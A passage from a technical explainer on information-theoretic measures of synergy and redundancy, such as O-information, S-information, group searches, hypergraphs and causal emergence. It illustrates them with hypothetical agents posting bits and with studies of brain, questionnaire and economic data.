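Adding a fourth agent that tosses its own coin to the XOR triplet leaves Ω at −1. The separate entropies add up to 4 bits and the joint entropy is 3, so TC is still 1. The fourth coin keeps its 1 bit of uncertainty even when the other three bits are known, so DTC is 3 − 1 = 2. Adding six more such agents would produce a group of ten with the same Ω, although seven of them are unrelated to the XOR triplet. Adding two agents that copy each other but are independent of the rest would also leave Ω unchanged, since any pair has an Ω of zero. A negative Ω therefore shows net synergy somewhere in the set, but not that every member contributes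 to it.

The same property causes trouble when an analyst cares about a particular outcome and adds it to the group as one more variable. If the outcome is a coin toss unrelated to the XOR triplet, Ω is still −1, although the agents carry no information about the outcome. Rosas, Mediano and Gastpar (2024), in *Characterising directed and undirected metrics of high-order interdependence*, split Ω for the agents and outcome combined into two terms. The first is the redundancy-synergy index, which adds up what each agent alone reveals about the outcome and subtracts what the agents reveal together. The second is the Ω that remains among the agents once the outcome is known. In the example, the first term is zero and the second is −1, so measuring synergy about a task still requires treating the outcome as a target.

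### When Ω is zero

An Ω near zero can mean that high-order dependence is absent, or that strong opposing effects cancel, as Caprioglio and Berthouze (2026) caution in *Heterophily as a generative mechanism for self-organized synergistic interdependencies*. S-information helps to tell these cases apart. It adds the two measures instead of subtracting them:

S = TC + DTC

This equals the sum of each member's mutual information with the rest of the group. *SΩI* (2024) says that S-information measures how strong the interactions are, while the sign of Ω indicates their kind. The next table shows both measures for six bits arranged in three ways.

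| Six bits | TC | DTC | Ω | S |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Six separate coins | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Three separate pairs of copies | 3 | 3 | 0 | 6 |
| An XOR triplet and, separately, three copies of a bit | 3 | 3 | 0 | 6 |

S-information distinguishes the separate coins from the other two systems, but it cannot distinguish plain pairs from synergy and redundancy that cancel. Here an analyst could tell those two apart by calculating Ω for smaller sets, since the canceling system contains a triplet with Ω = −1 and another with Ω = +1.

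Partial cancellation also occurs in real data. Rosas and colleagues analysed about 80,000 four-note chords from pieces by the Baroque composer Arcangelo Corelli and found a positive Ω overall. Most of the redundancy came from the viola and cello, which often play the same bass line. The two violins shared more information when the other parts were known than when those parts were ignored, which is a sign of synergy, but the redundancy in the bass line outweighed it.

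Ω can even be zero when no two members share any information. Suppose four agents each post 0, 1 or 2. A and B choose at random. C posts the remainder of A + B after division by 3, and D posts the remainder of A + 2B after the same division. Any two of the four posts are independent, yet any two determine the other two. Each of the four triplets is a synergistic group with an Ω of −1.58 bits. For all four agents together, TC and DTC are both 3.17 bits, so Ω is zero and doesn't reveal these overlapping groups.

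If one agent disappears, the other three still determine its post. This robustness offsets the synergy, but it is not the usual kind of redundancy, because no agent has a copy of another's post. Gutknecht and colleagues distinguish synergy from robustness. Information that no single source can supply is synergistic in one sense, but with more than two sources it can also survive the loss of any one of them.

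Changes in Ω are ambiguous for the same reason. Liardi and colleagues generated random distributions and fitted models that reproduce only the relationships between pairs. Ω was higher in the fitted models, which could mean more redundancy or less synergy. S-information was lower, so the models had lost dependence overall, and the researchers concluded that they had mostly lost synergy. (Randomly generated distributions with many variables usually have a negative Ω to begin with, so the sign alone is weak evidence of coordination.)

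### Breaking the number down

One refinement sorts dependence by order, meaning the number of variables one has to consider before it appears. Let uₖ be the average mutual information between two members for an observer who knows k − 1 of the others. The first term, u₁, covers ordinary pairwise links, and the last covers dependence that appears only when everyone else's value is known. Rosas, Gutknecht and colleagues (2024), in *Characterising high-order interdependence via entropic conjugation*, show that

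Ω = Σ (n − 2k) uₖ and S = n Σ uₖ

where k runs from 1 to n − 1. For four variables, the weights in Ω are 2, 0 and −2. In the system of four agents that post 0, 1 or 2, all the dependence is in the middle term: u₂ is 1.58 bits and the other two are zero. Ω gives this term no weight, but the list of terms makes it visible.

Entropic conjugation is the operation behind these weights. It replaces the entropy of each subset with the entropy of the members outside it, minus the joint entropy. This exchanges low orders for high ones, so u₁ swaps with the last term and TC becomes DTC. S-information stays the same, while Ω changes sign, which is why Ω counts as an even-handed comparison of low and high orders. Among the measures that conjugation either leaves unchanged or flips in sign, only these two need a number of entropies proportional to group size. For ten variables, they need 21 entropies,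 while the full list of terms needs 1,023.

The extra computation may often be unnecessary. In simulations of eight magnetic spins under three kinds of interaction, two components explained almost all the variation in the terms. One resembled S-information and the other Ω. However, eight spins with simple interactions are a narrow test, which doesn't cover a designed system like the four agents.

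Local O-information breaks Ω down by pattern instead. It replaces each entropy in the formula with the surprise of the values that actually occurred, so that every round receives its own score. The average over all rounds is Ω. For two coins and their AND, Ω is −0.19 bits, but the scores vary:

| Coins | AND | Local score |
|---|---|---|
| Both tails | 0 | +0.42 |
| One head, one tail | 0 | −0.58 |
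| Both heads | 1 | 0 |

When both coins show tails, either one is enough to prove that the result is 0, so the round is redundant. When they differ, the head alone is misleading, because it raises the probability of a 1 from a quarter to a half. Correcting this requires seeing both coins, so the round counts as synergistic.

*Quantifying high-order interdependencies on individual patterns via the local O-information* (Scagliarini, Marinazzo and colleagues, 2021) applied the method to chords in chorales by J. S. Bach. Synergistic chords tended to contain more dissonant intervals, while the most redundant ones were mostly consonant. The most redundant pattern of all was silence in all four voices. Similarly, if AI agents are often all idle at the same time, the idle rounds in their logs could be highly redundant and could mask synergy in the rounds where they work.

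Gradients of O-information measure each member's contribution to Ω. A member's gradient is the group's Ω minus the Ω of the group without that member. It is positive if the member adds mainly redundancy, negative if it adds mainly synergy, and zero if the member is a spectator.

Scagliarini, Nuzzi and colleagues (2022) prove in *Gradients of O-information* that adding one binary variable can raise Ω by at most 1 bit but can lower it by as much as n − 2 bits, where n is the size of the group including the new variable. Large redundancy therefore has to build up over several additions, while large synergy can appear with a single one. For example, nine independent fair coin flips have an Ω of zero, and adding a tenth bit set by their parity lowers it to −8. Someone who assembles a group one member at a time may see no sign of synergy until the last member joins.

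The paper also calculated gradients for 14 economic indicators, using quarterly US data from 1959 to 2020. Seven had significantly positive gradients, led by employee compensation at 0.59. Only private domestic investment had a significantly negative gradient, at −0.26. The paper also calculated second-order gradients, which measure how much one variable's gradient changes when another is present. Gross domestic product had no significant gradient of its own, but it had significantly negative second-order gradients with four other indicators. A variable with no significant gradient can therefore still take part in several synergistic relationships.

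A gradient also describes a member's role in only one group, and that role can be quite different in another. In the system where any two agents determine the other two, each agent's gradient is −1.58 within a triplet and +1.58 within the full group, the maximum for a variable with three possible values.

### Two systems with identical entropies

None of these refinements works on a pair of systems from *Multivariate Dependence Beyond Shannon Information* (James and Crutchfield, 2016). Both systems have three variables, X, Y and Z, and each variable has four equally likely values. We can treat the variables as three agents that each post two bits per round. X posts X₀ and X₁, Y posts Y₀ and Y₁, and Z posts Z₀ and Z₁.

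In the dyadic system, each pair of agents shares a private bit: X₀ = Y₁, Y₀ = Z₁ and Z₀ = X₁. In the triadic system, X₀, Y₀ and Z₀ form an XOR triplet, while X₁, Y₁ and Z₁ are copies of one bit. These are the last two arrangements in the table of six bits, with the bits now divided among three agents.

Each agent has 2 bits of entropy in both systems, and any two agents have a joint entropy of 3 bits. In the dyadic system, this is because the two agents share one bit. In the triadic system, the 3 bits are the common bit and two bits of the XOR triplet. The third agent adds no entropy in either system, so the joint entropy of all three is also 3 bits.

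| In bits | Dyadic | Triadic |
|---|---|---|
| Entropy of each agent | 2 | 2 |
| Entropy of each pair | 3 | 3 |
| Entropy of all three | 3 | 3 |
| TC | 3 | 3 |
| DTC | 3 | 3 |
| Ω | 0 | 0 |
| S-information | 6 | 6 |

A group of three has only these seven entropies, and they are the same in both systems, so no measure that adds and subtracts them can distinguish the two, including the decomposition by order. All the gradients are zero because Ω is zero for the triplet and for every pair. Local O-information can't distinguish them either. Both systems have eight possible patterns, each with probability 1/8, and local O-information is zero for every pattern.

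The full probabilities differ, so measures that use them in other ways can tell the two systems apart. James and Crutchfield surveyed more than two dozen measures and found five that do. One of these, connected information, measures how much dependence remains after accounting for all the pairs. It equals the entropy of the most random distribution with the same pairwise relationships as the data, minus the actual joint entropy. The result is zero for the dyadic system, where the pairs determine everything, and 1 bit for the triadic system, where the pairs don't reveal the XOR rule.

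Partial information decomposition can also distinguish the dyadic system from the triadic one if the redundancy function is suitable. With two agents as sources and the third as the target, BROJA gives 2 bits of unique information for the dyadic system, and 1 bit each of redundancy and synergy for the triadic one. I_min gives 1 bit of redundancy and 1 bit of synergy for both, so it wrongly indicates a synergistic group in the dyadic system, which has only pairwise dependencies. James and Crutchfield do not regard decomposition as a complete solution, because the analyst must single out one variable as the target.

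Jansma (2023), in *Higher-Order Interactions and their Duals Reveal Synergy and Logical Dependence Beyond Shannon-Information*, avoids choosing a target by comparing the log-probabilities of particular patterns. The resulting three-way interaction is zero for the dyadic system and negative for the triadic one. Many of the patterns never occur, and the logarithm of zero is undefined, so Jansma gives each of those a small probability ε. The triadic result becomes more negative as ε shrinks, so its sign is informative in this example, but its size depends on the arbitrary choice of ε.

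A simpler remedy is to record the agents' bits separately. Ω then detects the XOR triplet among X₀, Y₀ and Z₀, and detects no synergistic triplet in the dyadic system. This requires knowing how to split the variables. If a log gives each agent one of four action labels per round, it merges the two bits, and Ω calculated from the labels would be zero even for a team that follows an XOR rule in every round. James and Crutchfield also construct larger systems whose high-order rules produce the same entropies as purely pairwise rules, so the problem also occurs with more than three variables.

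## Finding groups that overlap

O-information (Ω) measures one set of variables at a time. To find the synergistic groups in a system, an analyst has to score many candidate sets and decide which of those with a negative Ω count as groups. That decision is difficult even when the system is small enough to score every set.

### Five bits and three groups

Suppose five agents each post one bit per round. A, B and D toss separate fair coins. C posts 1 when A's and B's bits differ and 0 otherwise, and E applies the same rule to C's and D's bits. As in the earlier system of five agents, two XOR teams share one member, but here that member is C, which passes the first team's result to the second. The agents form 16 sets of three or more:

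| Set, values in bits | Joint entropy | TC | DTC | Ω |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| {A,B,C} | 2 | 1 | 2 | −1 |
| {C,D,E} | 2 | 1 | 2 | −1 |
| Each of the other eight triplets | 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| {A,B,D,E} | 3 | 1 | 3 | −2 |
| Each of the other four sets of four | 3 | 1 | 2 | −1 |
| All five | 3 | 2 | 3 | −1 |

Half of the 16 sets have a negative Ω, but most of those include members that add no synergy. The drop-one test screens out these sets by removing each member in turn and recalculating Ω. A set passes only if Ω rises every time, which means every member's gradient is negative.

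The set {A,B,C,D} fails because D adds no synergy, and removing it leaves Ω at −1. The full set fails because removing C lowers Ω from −1 to −2. Only {A,B,C}, {C,D,E} and {A,B,D,E} pass. Removing any member from one of these sets leaves independent bits, whose Ω is zero.

The two triplets share C, and {A,B,D,E} shares A and B with one triplet and D and E with the other. Each group follows a parity rule, and any two of the three rules imply the third. A designer could have made E post the parity of A, B and D without using C, and the log would look the same. The log therefore can't show which two rules the designer built in, although an intervention on C could.

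The strongest group, {A,B,D,E}, leaves out C. An analyst who reported only that group would miss the agent that connects the two teams.

Partitioning the agents does no better, because the three groups all overlap and separate blocks can keep at most one of them whole. The five agents have a total correlation of 2 bits. If the blocks are {A,B,C} and {D,E}, the first contains 1 bit and the second contains none, since D and E are independent of each other. The missing bit is the mutual information between the blocks. Every division into two or more blocks loses at least 1 bit. Putting all five agents in one block keeps both bits, but that block fails the drop-one test and doesn't identify the groups inside it.

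### Searching when there are too many sets

Twenty agents form just over a million sets of three or more, 30 form about a billion, and 200 form about 10⁶⁰. *THOI* (Belloli, Mediano and colleagues, 2025) presents a software library that calculated Ω for every such set among 30 variables in 5.8 hours on a laptop. At the same speed, 40 variables would take about eight months, because they form about a thousand times as many sets.

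THOI is fast partly because of a simplification that is common in this field. It ranks each variable's values, maps the ranks onto a bell curve and treats the result as Gaussian, which means that the correlations between pairs determine all the dependence. If R is the table of correlations for a set, then

TC = −½ log₂ det R

where det R is the table's determinant. The determinant is 1 when all the correlations are zero and approaches 0 as the dependence becomes very strong. Ω then follows from the TC of the set and of each smaller set with one member missing, so the library never has to estimate how often each joint pattern occurs.

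This shortcut fails completely on the five-bit example because all the pairwise correlations are zero. The formula therefore gives a TC of zero for every set, and the search finds no groups. Gaussian data can contain a milder kind of synergy. Suppose C is instead the sum of A, B and some noise, where A, B and the noise are independent and have equal variance. Then A and B are uncorrelated but become correlated once C is known, and Ω is −0.21 bits.

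Liardi and colleagues fitted pairwise models to random distributions. The models reproduced the averages and covariances to within about 1% but lost synergy, and the loss grew with the number of variables. If agents choose among only a few actions and the log is long enough, counting the joint patterns directly is safer than fitting a pairwise model.

In systems with only pairwise interactions, the signs of those interactions could shorten the search. *Synergistic Motifs in Gaussian Systems* (2025) reports that synergy can dominate in a set only if it contains a triangle of interactions with an odd number of negative signs. This happens, for example, when two members each push a third up but push each other down. A search could skip sets without such a triangle, but it would also miss XOR triplets, which have no pairwise interactions.

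The simplest way to explore a large system is to draw sets at random and calculate Ω for each. This gives a good estimate of how common synergistic sets are, but it is likely to miss the strongest ones.

Greedy search builds sets one member at a time. THOI's version checks every triplet and keeps a fixed number of the best. It tries adding each remaining variable to each of these, keeps the best results, and repeats until the sets reach the required size. Because it never removes a member, it can miss the strongest group. In the five-bit example, a greedy search that keeps the two best triplets starts from {A,B,C} and {C,D,E}. Adding any agent to either leaves Ω at −1. The search never reaches {A,B,D,E} because that group's triplets all score zero and are discarded. It would have to keep seven of the ten triplets to guarantee finding the strongest group.

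Simulated annealing can undo earlier choices. It borrows its name from the slow cooling of hot metal, and the version in the brain study by Varley and colleagues works as follows:

1. Pick a random set of the chosen size and calculate its Ω.
2. Replace one member, or sometimes two or three, with randomly chosen variables, and recalculate Ω.
3. If Ω has fallen, keep the new set. If it has risen by an amount Δ, keep the new set with probability e^(−Δ/T), where T is the "temperature".
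4. Lower T slightly and return to step 2.

The temperature starts at 1, where the search accepts a rise of 0.1 about 90% of the time. Once the temperature has fallen to 0.02, the search accepts the same rise less than 1% of the time. Accepting rises early on helps the search escape sets that are better than their close neighbours but far from the best overall. THOI also offers a version that can add or remove members, so the analyst doesn't have to fix the set size in advance.

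A single annealing run can still get stuck. In *Efficient Search Algorithms for Identifying Synergistic Associations in High-Dimensional Datasets*, Hourican, Li and colleagues (2024) searched for synergistic triplets among 1,426 blood measurements from 336 people. They ran annealing 100 times, and 66 runs found one of the 107 best triplets. Steering the search towards variables that shared little information with the current members raised this only to 68. They found particle swarm optimisation more reliable. It moves many candidate triplets at once, nudging each towards its own best result so far and the best result any of them has found. Checking every triplet in their datasets took about a week, while the searches took two to three hours.

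Hourican's group also tried to avoid a search by looking for triangles in a network of pairs, but the outcome depended on how they measured synergy. About 96% of the triangles built from pairs with high mutual information were more synergistic than the median triplet by a measure from partial information decomposition, but none were by O-information. The two measures can disagree because strongly linked variables can have a lot of synergy and even more redundancy.

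### A test with known groups

Belloli and colleagues tested greedy search and annealing on an artificial system of 100 variables in five independent blocks of 20. Two blocks were redundant and two were synergistic, with one strong and one weak block of each kind. The variables in the last block were independent of one another. The synergy and redundancy canceled exactly, so Ω for the whole system was zero.

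Both methods recovered the blocks. The most synergistic set of 20 variables they found was the strong synergistic block, and the most synergistic set of 40 was both synergistic blocks together. The greedy search needed 20 repeats to find the most redundant sets, but about a hundred times as many to find the most synergistic ones. The synergy in these blocks depends on one variable that combines the others, so a set has no synergy until that variable is added.

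The result at 40 also shows a problem with searching for the lowest Ω. The two synergistic blocks are independent, and Ω adds up across independent parts, so together they score lower than either does alone. The drop-one test doesn't detect this. Two independent XOR triplets have a combined Ω of −2, and removing any of the six members raises it to −1, so the combined set passes. An analyst also has to check whether a set splits into parts that share no information.

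Beyond 40 variables, the searches mostly added members of the independent block. The drop-one test removes these spectators. Because the five blocks shared no members, the experiment doesn't show how well either method recovers overlapping groups.

### Overlapping groups in the human cortex

The brain study by Varley and colleagues is the fullest demonstration of such a search on real data. They combined all the scans into one table of correlations among the 200 regions and calculated Ω with the Gaussian formula. For all 200 regions together, Ω was about +114 bits, and in the second group of people it was about +67 bits, so redundancy dominated in both.

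The results were different for smaller sets. Among randomly sampled sets of ten regions, 0.41% had a negative Ω. That share amounts to about 92 trillion sets, because there are so many ways to choose ten regions from 200.

Varley and colleagues searched for the strongest synergistic sets by running annealing 5,000 times for each size from 3 to 30 regions. The runs found synergistic sets of up to 24 regions, with the lowest Ω at about ten. At that size, the 5,000 runs ended in 4,021 different sets for the first group of people and 4,166 for the second. The researchers favour the explanation that the cortex has a large reserve of different sets with almost equally strong synergy. Many runs could also have stopped short of the best solution, but the researchers find this less likely because repeated runs gave very similar results.

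Thousands of different sets can still overlap heavily, since two sets may differ by a single region. The researchers took random samples of 500 synergistic ten-region sets, grouped the sets in each sample by shared members, and usually found nine to eleven clusters.

The drop-one test shows how far the synergy extends:

| Regions in the set | Share of annealed sets that passed |
|---|---|
| 4 | 99.08% |
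| 6 | 92.92% |
| 8 | 84.14% |
| 10 | 64.04% |
| 15 | 0.04% |
| More than 15 | None |

Annealing returned sets of 20 regions with a negative Ω, but every set included at least one region that added nothing or added redundancy, so the synergy came from a smaller core. Without the test, the study would have overestimated the size of its groups.

The article describes the test in two ways that treat spectators differently. According to the results section, Ω has to rise after every removal. The methods section rejects a set only if some removal lowers Ω, so a set with a spectator can pass, because removing the spectator leaves Ω unchanged. In the five-bit example, this looser rule would accept seven groups instead of three. In real data, removing an unrelated region rarely leaves Ω exactly the same, so estimation noise could determine whether the set passes under either rule.

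As Varley and colleagues say, these groups are invisible to ordinary network analysis, at least when the network keeps only strong links. But they calculated every Ω from the same pairwise correlations that such a network is built from. Their method can reveal synergy that those correlations imply, but it would miss any group of regions that follows an XOR-like rule.

The findings also depend on the researchers' decision to remove the signal common to all regions before the analysis. When they added shared slow fluctuations back in, the search could no longer recover the original groups, because redundancy outweighed the synergy. If AI agents all respond to the same events, redundancy could hide synergistic groups in their logs in the same way. Results from the two groups of people also agreed only moderately on which regions appeared most often in the strongest ten-region sets, with a rank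 correlation of 0.52.

### From candidates to a hypergraph

A hypergraph is a network whose links, called hyperedges, can each join any number of members. The five-bit example becomes a hypergraph with five points and three hyperedges, two of which include C. A related structure, the simplicial complex, suits synergy less well because it must include every subset of each group. It would therefore also link A to B, although their bits are independent. Hyperedges can represent either mechanism or behaviour, as Pérez-Reche notes, and those based on Ω represent only behaviour.

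Marinazzo, Van Roozendaal and colleagues (2022), in *An information-theoretic approach to hypergraph psychometrics*, set out a procedure for turning candidate sets into hyperedges. They designed it for questionnaires, where each item is a variable, and used it on sets of three to five items:

1. Calculate Ω for every set.
2. Resample the respondents many times to obtain a confidence interval for each Ω. Keep the sets whose interval excludes zero, after correcting for the number of tests.
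3. Compare each remaining set with the sets inside it that have one member fewer. Discard it if the confidence intervals overlap, because the extra member has made no clear difference.
4. Put the sets with a negative Ω in one hypergraph and those with a positive Ω in another.

Step 3 serves a similar purpose to the drop-one test but allows for uncertainty in the estimates. On artificial data with nine separate triplets, the procedure found those triplets and no larger groups. When the researchers connected triplets in clusters of four, synergistic triplets appeared even where the original ones were redundant or had no internal dependence. Weak links between groups can therefore create hyperedges that the designer of the data did not specify.

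The correction in step 2 is essential because there are so many sets to test. A questionnaire with 91 items has 121,485 triplets. If all the answers were unrelated and an analyst tested every triplet at the 1% level, about 1,200 would pass by chance. Including sets of four and five items brings the number of sets to about 49 million.

Possenti, Girelli and colleagues (2026), in *Multiplex Hypergraph Modeling of Higher Order Structures in Psychometric Networks*, faced these numbers when they analysed a 91-item questionnaire answered by about 1,200 women with eating disorders. They tested only selected candidates and compared each one with surrogate data made by shuffling the answers to every item separately, which preserves how often people gave each answer but destroys all dependence between items. They then applied the Benjamini–Hochberg correction, which limits the expected share of false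 discoveries among the accepted sets. They also discarded values of Ω between −0.15 and 0.15 as negligible, and applied the resampling and subset checks.

In each of four diagnostic groups, the synergistic hyperedges covered all or nearly all of the 91 items, while the redundant ones covered between 15 and 27. Most synergistic hyperedges joined four items, often from different parts of the questionnaire. The redundant ones mainly joined similar questions about eating and body image. In the brain results, synergistic sets also tended to cross the boundaries of the standard systems.

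The choice of candidates could have affected these findings. Some came from clusters of strong pairwise links, which are unlikely to contain much synergy if synergy usually joins weakly linked variables, as it did in the brain data. The researchers partly made up for this by also testing combinations of items from different subscales, whether or not the items were strongly linked. They made their surrogate data by shuffling each item separately, which removes all dependence between items, including pairwise links. A significant result therefore shows that the items depend on one another, but not that the dependence goes beyond pairs.

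Searching and testing on the same data can also make chance differences look significant. Belloli and colleagues compared brain scans of 16 people awake and under deep anaesthesia, and searched the possible sets drawn from 55 brain regions for those whose Ω changed most. They found very large differences with p-values below 0.001, but didn't correct for multiple comparisons. About one set in a thousand would reach that level by chance, and 55 regions form about 36 quadrillion sets. A fairer baseline would come from repeatedly shuffling the labels "awake" and "anaesthetised", rerunning the whole search, and recording the largest difference each time.

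Hyperedges can also be found without Ω. *Interaction Measures, Partition Lattices and Kernel Tests for High-Order Interactions* (2023) proposes testing directly for joint dependence at each group size. A detected group counts as purely synergistic if the tests detect none of its subgroups that are one member smaller, purely redundant if they detect all of them, and mixed if they detect only some. All three groups in the five-bit example would count as purely synergistic. However, with a small dataset, the tests could miss dependence in the smaller groups and make a mixed group look purely synergistic.

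### Three ways to treat overlap

After the tests, an analyst has to decide what to do with groups that share members. One option is to keep every group that passes. This suits agents that work in several teams. In the five-bit example, it keeps both teams and the group that their rules imply.

The number of implied groups can grow quickly. Suppose 21 agents form a chain of ten XOR triplets, each sharing one member with the next. The ten parity rules imply others, and 1,023 groups pass the drop-one test. Many of these only combine independent parts of the chain. Removing them leaves 55 groups, still far more than the ten triplets the designer built. The strongest group has 12 members and an Ω of −10, and it includes none of the nine agents that connect the triplets.

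Copies also inflate the list. If an agent F copies A in the XOR triplet of A, B and C, then {F,B,C} has an Ω of −1 too. Hourican and colleagues call such duplicates echoes. In one of their remedies, they start with the strongest group and look at groups of the same size that differ from it by one member. If merging the two gives a group with less synergy than the weaker one, they discard the weaker one. Here the merged group {A,B,C,F} has an Ω of zero, so they discard {F,B,C}.

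This rule can also delete groups that are not echoes. In the earlier system where four agents post 0, 1 or 2, all four triplets are synergistic, but the full set has an Ω of zero. The rule would therefore keep one triplet and discard the other three, even though no agent copies another.

A simpler version discards the weaker group only if the two members that differ share a lot of information. It would keep all four triplets in that system. At one threshold on the blood data, it removed 62% of the 100 most synergistic triplets and 80% of the top 1,100.

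Hourican's group advises against removing similar variables before the search begins. In their data, two cholesterol measurements shared more information than about 98% of pairs. One of them formed a strongly synergistic triplet with two other measurements (Ω = −1.22). Replacing it with the other cholesterol measurement changed Ω to −0.16.

Another option is to keep only local maxima of synergy, meaning groups whose Ω does not fall when the analyst adds a member, removes one or swaps one for an outsider. Overlapping groups can all pass this test, because each is compared only with groups one change away.

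In the five-bit example, the result depends on how the rule treats ties. {A,B,C} has the same Ω as {A,B,C,D}, so a rule that requires a group to score higher than all its neighbours would keep only {A,B,D,E}. If the rule settles ties in favour of the smaller set, all three groups remain. The annealed brain sets are probably close to local maxima among sets of the same size. The drop-one test compares them with smaller sets, but the procedure doesn't check whether adding a region would improve them.

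The strictest option is to allow only one winner among overlapping candidates. The best-known example is the exclusion rule in integrated information theory, neuroscientist Giulio Tononi's theory of consciousness. Each candidate system has a value, Φ, that measures how much of its cause-and-effect structure would disappear if it were cut at its weakest point. Under this rule, only the candidate with the highest Φ among those that overlap is conscious.

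With Ω in place of Φ, {A,B,D,E} wins in the five-bit example and excludes both triplets, which leaves C by itself. The result is again a partition, with the same losses as before. It also depends on how Ω is scaled, because dividing each Ω by the lowest possible value for a group of that size makes all three groups tie at 1.

Searching with Ω can also group unrelated teams together. If two XOR teams have no contact with each other, each team has an Ω of −1 and the combined set has −2, so a search for the most negative Ω selects the combined set. Φ avoids this because it is zero for any system that splits into independent parts.

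An exclusion rule would discard almost all of the groups found in the brain data. Annealing found 4,021 sets of ten regions, but at most 20 such sets can fit into 200 regions without overlapping. Integrated information theory excludes overlapping groups because, under the theory, the same elements can't support several separate consciousnesses at once. This restriction doesn't apply to teams, because the same agent can serve on several.

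## Measures over time: groups that predict their own future

The search for synergistic groups ignores the order of the rounds in a log. Shuffling the rounds would leave every O-information (Ω) value unchanged, even though it would destroy anything that carries over from one round to the next. A negative Ω is therefore no evidence that a group persists.

In a hypothetical team of three agents, A and B toss new coins every round and C posts the XOR of their bits. Ω is −1, but one round's bits don't help predict the next round's. In a second team, A and B also toss coins, but C chooses its bit so that the team's parity (whether the number of 1s is even or odd) stays the same as in the previous round nine times out of ten. The parity therefore typically lasts for several rounds. But all eight patterns of bits are equally common in a long log of this team, so Ω is zero and a search based on Ω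 would miss the team.

Time-delayed mutual information detects the difference. It is the mutual information between a variable's value now, X, and a value after some delay, X′:

I(X; X′)

*Improved estimators of causal emergence for large systems* (Sas, Rosas and colleagues, 2026) uses it to measure how well a system's past states predict its future ones. This measure is zero for the first team as a whole. For the second team as a whole, it is 0.53 bits at a delay of one round and 0.32 bits at two. Only the second team's parity is predictable. The measure is zero for each member, and even all three current bits together don't help predict any one member's next bit.

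The result depends on the delay. An agent that usually repeats what it posted two rounds ago has a time-delayed mutual information of zero at a delay of one round and 0.53 bits at a delay of two. An analyst who tries only one delay can therefore miss a group whose past predicts its future only at a longer delay.

### Three forms of individuality

*The information theory of individuality* (Krakauer, Bertschinger and colleagues, 2020) defines an individual as an aggregate that carries information from its past into its future. The definition is meant to identify biological individuals without relying on cell membranes or reproduction. Most worker ants never reproduce, for example, yet their colony persists and adapts. Under this definition, individuality is a matter of degree, and one individual can contain others.

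Let S be the current state of a candidate group, S′ its next state, and E the current state of its environment, meaning everything in the data outside the group. The information that S and E together carry about S′ can be split in two ways:

I(S,E; S′) = I(S; S′) + I(E; S′|S)

I(S,E; S′) = I(E; S′) + I(S; S′|E)

Three of these terms serve as measures of individuality:

- Organismal individuality, A* = I(S; S′), is everything the group's current state reveals about its next one. It includes information that the environment also carries.
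- Colonial individuality, A = I(S; S′|E), is what the group's state adds for an observer who already knows the environment.
- Environmentally determined individuality, nC = I(E; S′|S), is what the environment adds for an observer who already knows the group. When it is zero, the group is "informationally closed".

In partial information decomposition (PID), A* contains redundancy and the group's unique information. A contains the group's unique information and the synergy between group and environment, and nC contains that synergy and the environment's unique information.

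The next table shows the measures for a group and an environment of one bit each. The environment's bit is a new coin toss every round, except in the third row, where it alternates between 0 and 1.

| What the group posts | A* | A | nC |
|---|---|---|---|
| The opposite of its own last bit | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| The last bit of a coin-tossing environment | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| The last bit of an alternating environment | 1 | 0 | 0 |
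| The XOR of its own last bit and the environment's | 0 | 1 | 1 |

A* gives the same score to a group that keeps its own rhythm and a group that follows an outside clock. A differs between them, but only if the data include the clock. In the last row, neither the group nor the environment alone predicts the next state, so A* falls below A. *The Information Theory of Individuality* (Krakauer, Bertschinger and colleagues, 2014), an earlier version of the theory, calls this case complementary. In that version, a high nC is a sign that the analyst picked the wrong unit. The later version treats it as a form of individuality in its own right, like that of a vortex in a fluid with uneven temperatures.

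To find a group's boundary, Krakauer and colleagues suggest moving variables from the environment into the group for as long as this improves the group's prediction of itself. But A* and A never fall when the group grows. For example, adding an unrelated agent that repeats its own last bit nine times out of ten raises A* by 0.53 bits, so the procedure would include it. The largest possible group always has the highest score or ties for it, so finding a boundary requires a penalty on size, which the theory doesn't specify.

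All three measures also depend on which states occurred. In *Quantifying system-environment synergistic information by effective information decomposition*, Yang, Pan and Zhang (2025) object that the scores can therefore change with the starting conditions and the length of the run, even when the rules of interaction stay the same. They instead calculate what would happen if someone set the group and the environment to every combination of states equally often. Synergy is then the information the two together give about the group's next state, minus the information each gives alone.

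This treatment identifies the group that follows a clock: setting the group's own bit has no effect on what it posts next, so its self-prediction drops from 1 bit to zero. The XOR group has 1 bit of synergy. However, the calculation requires knowing the rules of interaction. Yang and colleagues show that machine learning can recover such rules from data, but if some combinations never occur in the log, there is little basis for learning what would follow from them.

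### Macro signals and emergence capacity

A macro signal is a quantity V computed from the whole group, such as the team's parity or the average position of a flock. For an observer who knows every member's state, V adds nothing, so it may seem that V cannot have any predictive power of its own. Rosas, Mediano and colleagues (2020), in *Reconciling emergences*, resolve this by comparing V with the members one at a time. They call V causally emergent if it has unique information about the group's next state, X′, that no single member has:

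Un(V; X′|X) > 0

"Causal" here means only that V helps predict the future, unless the data come from interventions. A stricter version requires that no set of up to k members provides the information. In the second team, parity meets this requirement with 0.53 bits even when k is 2, because no pair of members reveals anything about the next parity.

Whether the parity counts as emergent depends on what is included in each member's state. If C's log entry also included the bits it had read from A and B, the parity could be computed from C alone and would no longer be emergent. The same question arises with AI agents whenever their logs record the messages they have received along with their actions.

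Unlike the unique-information criterion, emergence capacity doesn't require a macro signal to test. It is the synergy that the members' current states have about the group's whole next state. Rosas and colleagues prove that a group has some emergent macro signal exactly when this synergy is positive, and that no signal's unique information can exceed it. An analyst could therefore rule out emergence without guessing which signal to try.

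Calculating emergence capacity is harder because it requires a PID redundancy function and the full joint statistics of the group. Riedl and Rosas describe a common shortcut: calculate it for every pair of agents and take the median. For the second team, this gives zero because the current bits of any two members don't help predict their next bits. The shortcut misses persistence that appears only when three members are considered together.

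Emergence capacity can also indicate synergy between agents that have no contact. Suppose two such agents each repeat their own last bit nine times out of ten, and the target is the pair of next bits. This resembles the disputed case of two coins whose target is the pair itself. The agents' emergence capacity is 0.53 bits under I_min or minimum mutual information (MMI), but zero under BROJA.

### Ψ, and how redundancy pushes it below zero

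Rosas and colleagues also provide a practical criterion, Ψ, which avoids the choice of a redundancy function. It is the macro signal's prediction of itself minus the sum of the members' separate predictions of it:

Ψ = I(V; V′) − Σ I(Xⱼ; V′)

A positive Ψ is sufficient for V to be causally emergent. Computing Ψ for ten agents takes only eleven mutual informations, each between the next macro signal and one other variable. In the second team, parity carries 0.53 bits of information about its own next value and no single member carries any, so Ψ is 0.53 bits.

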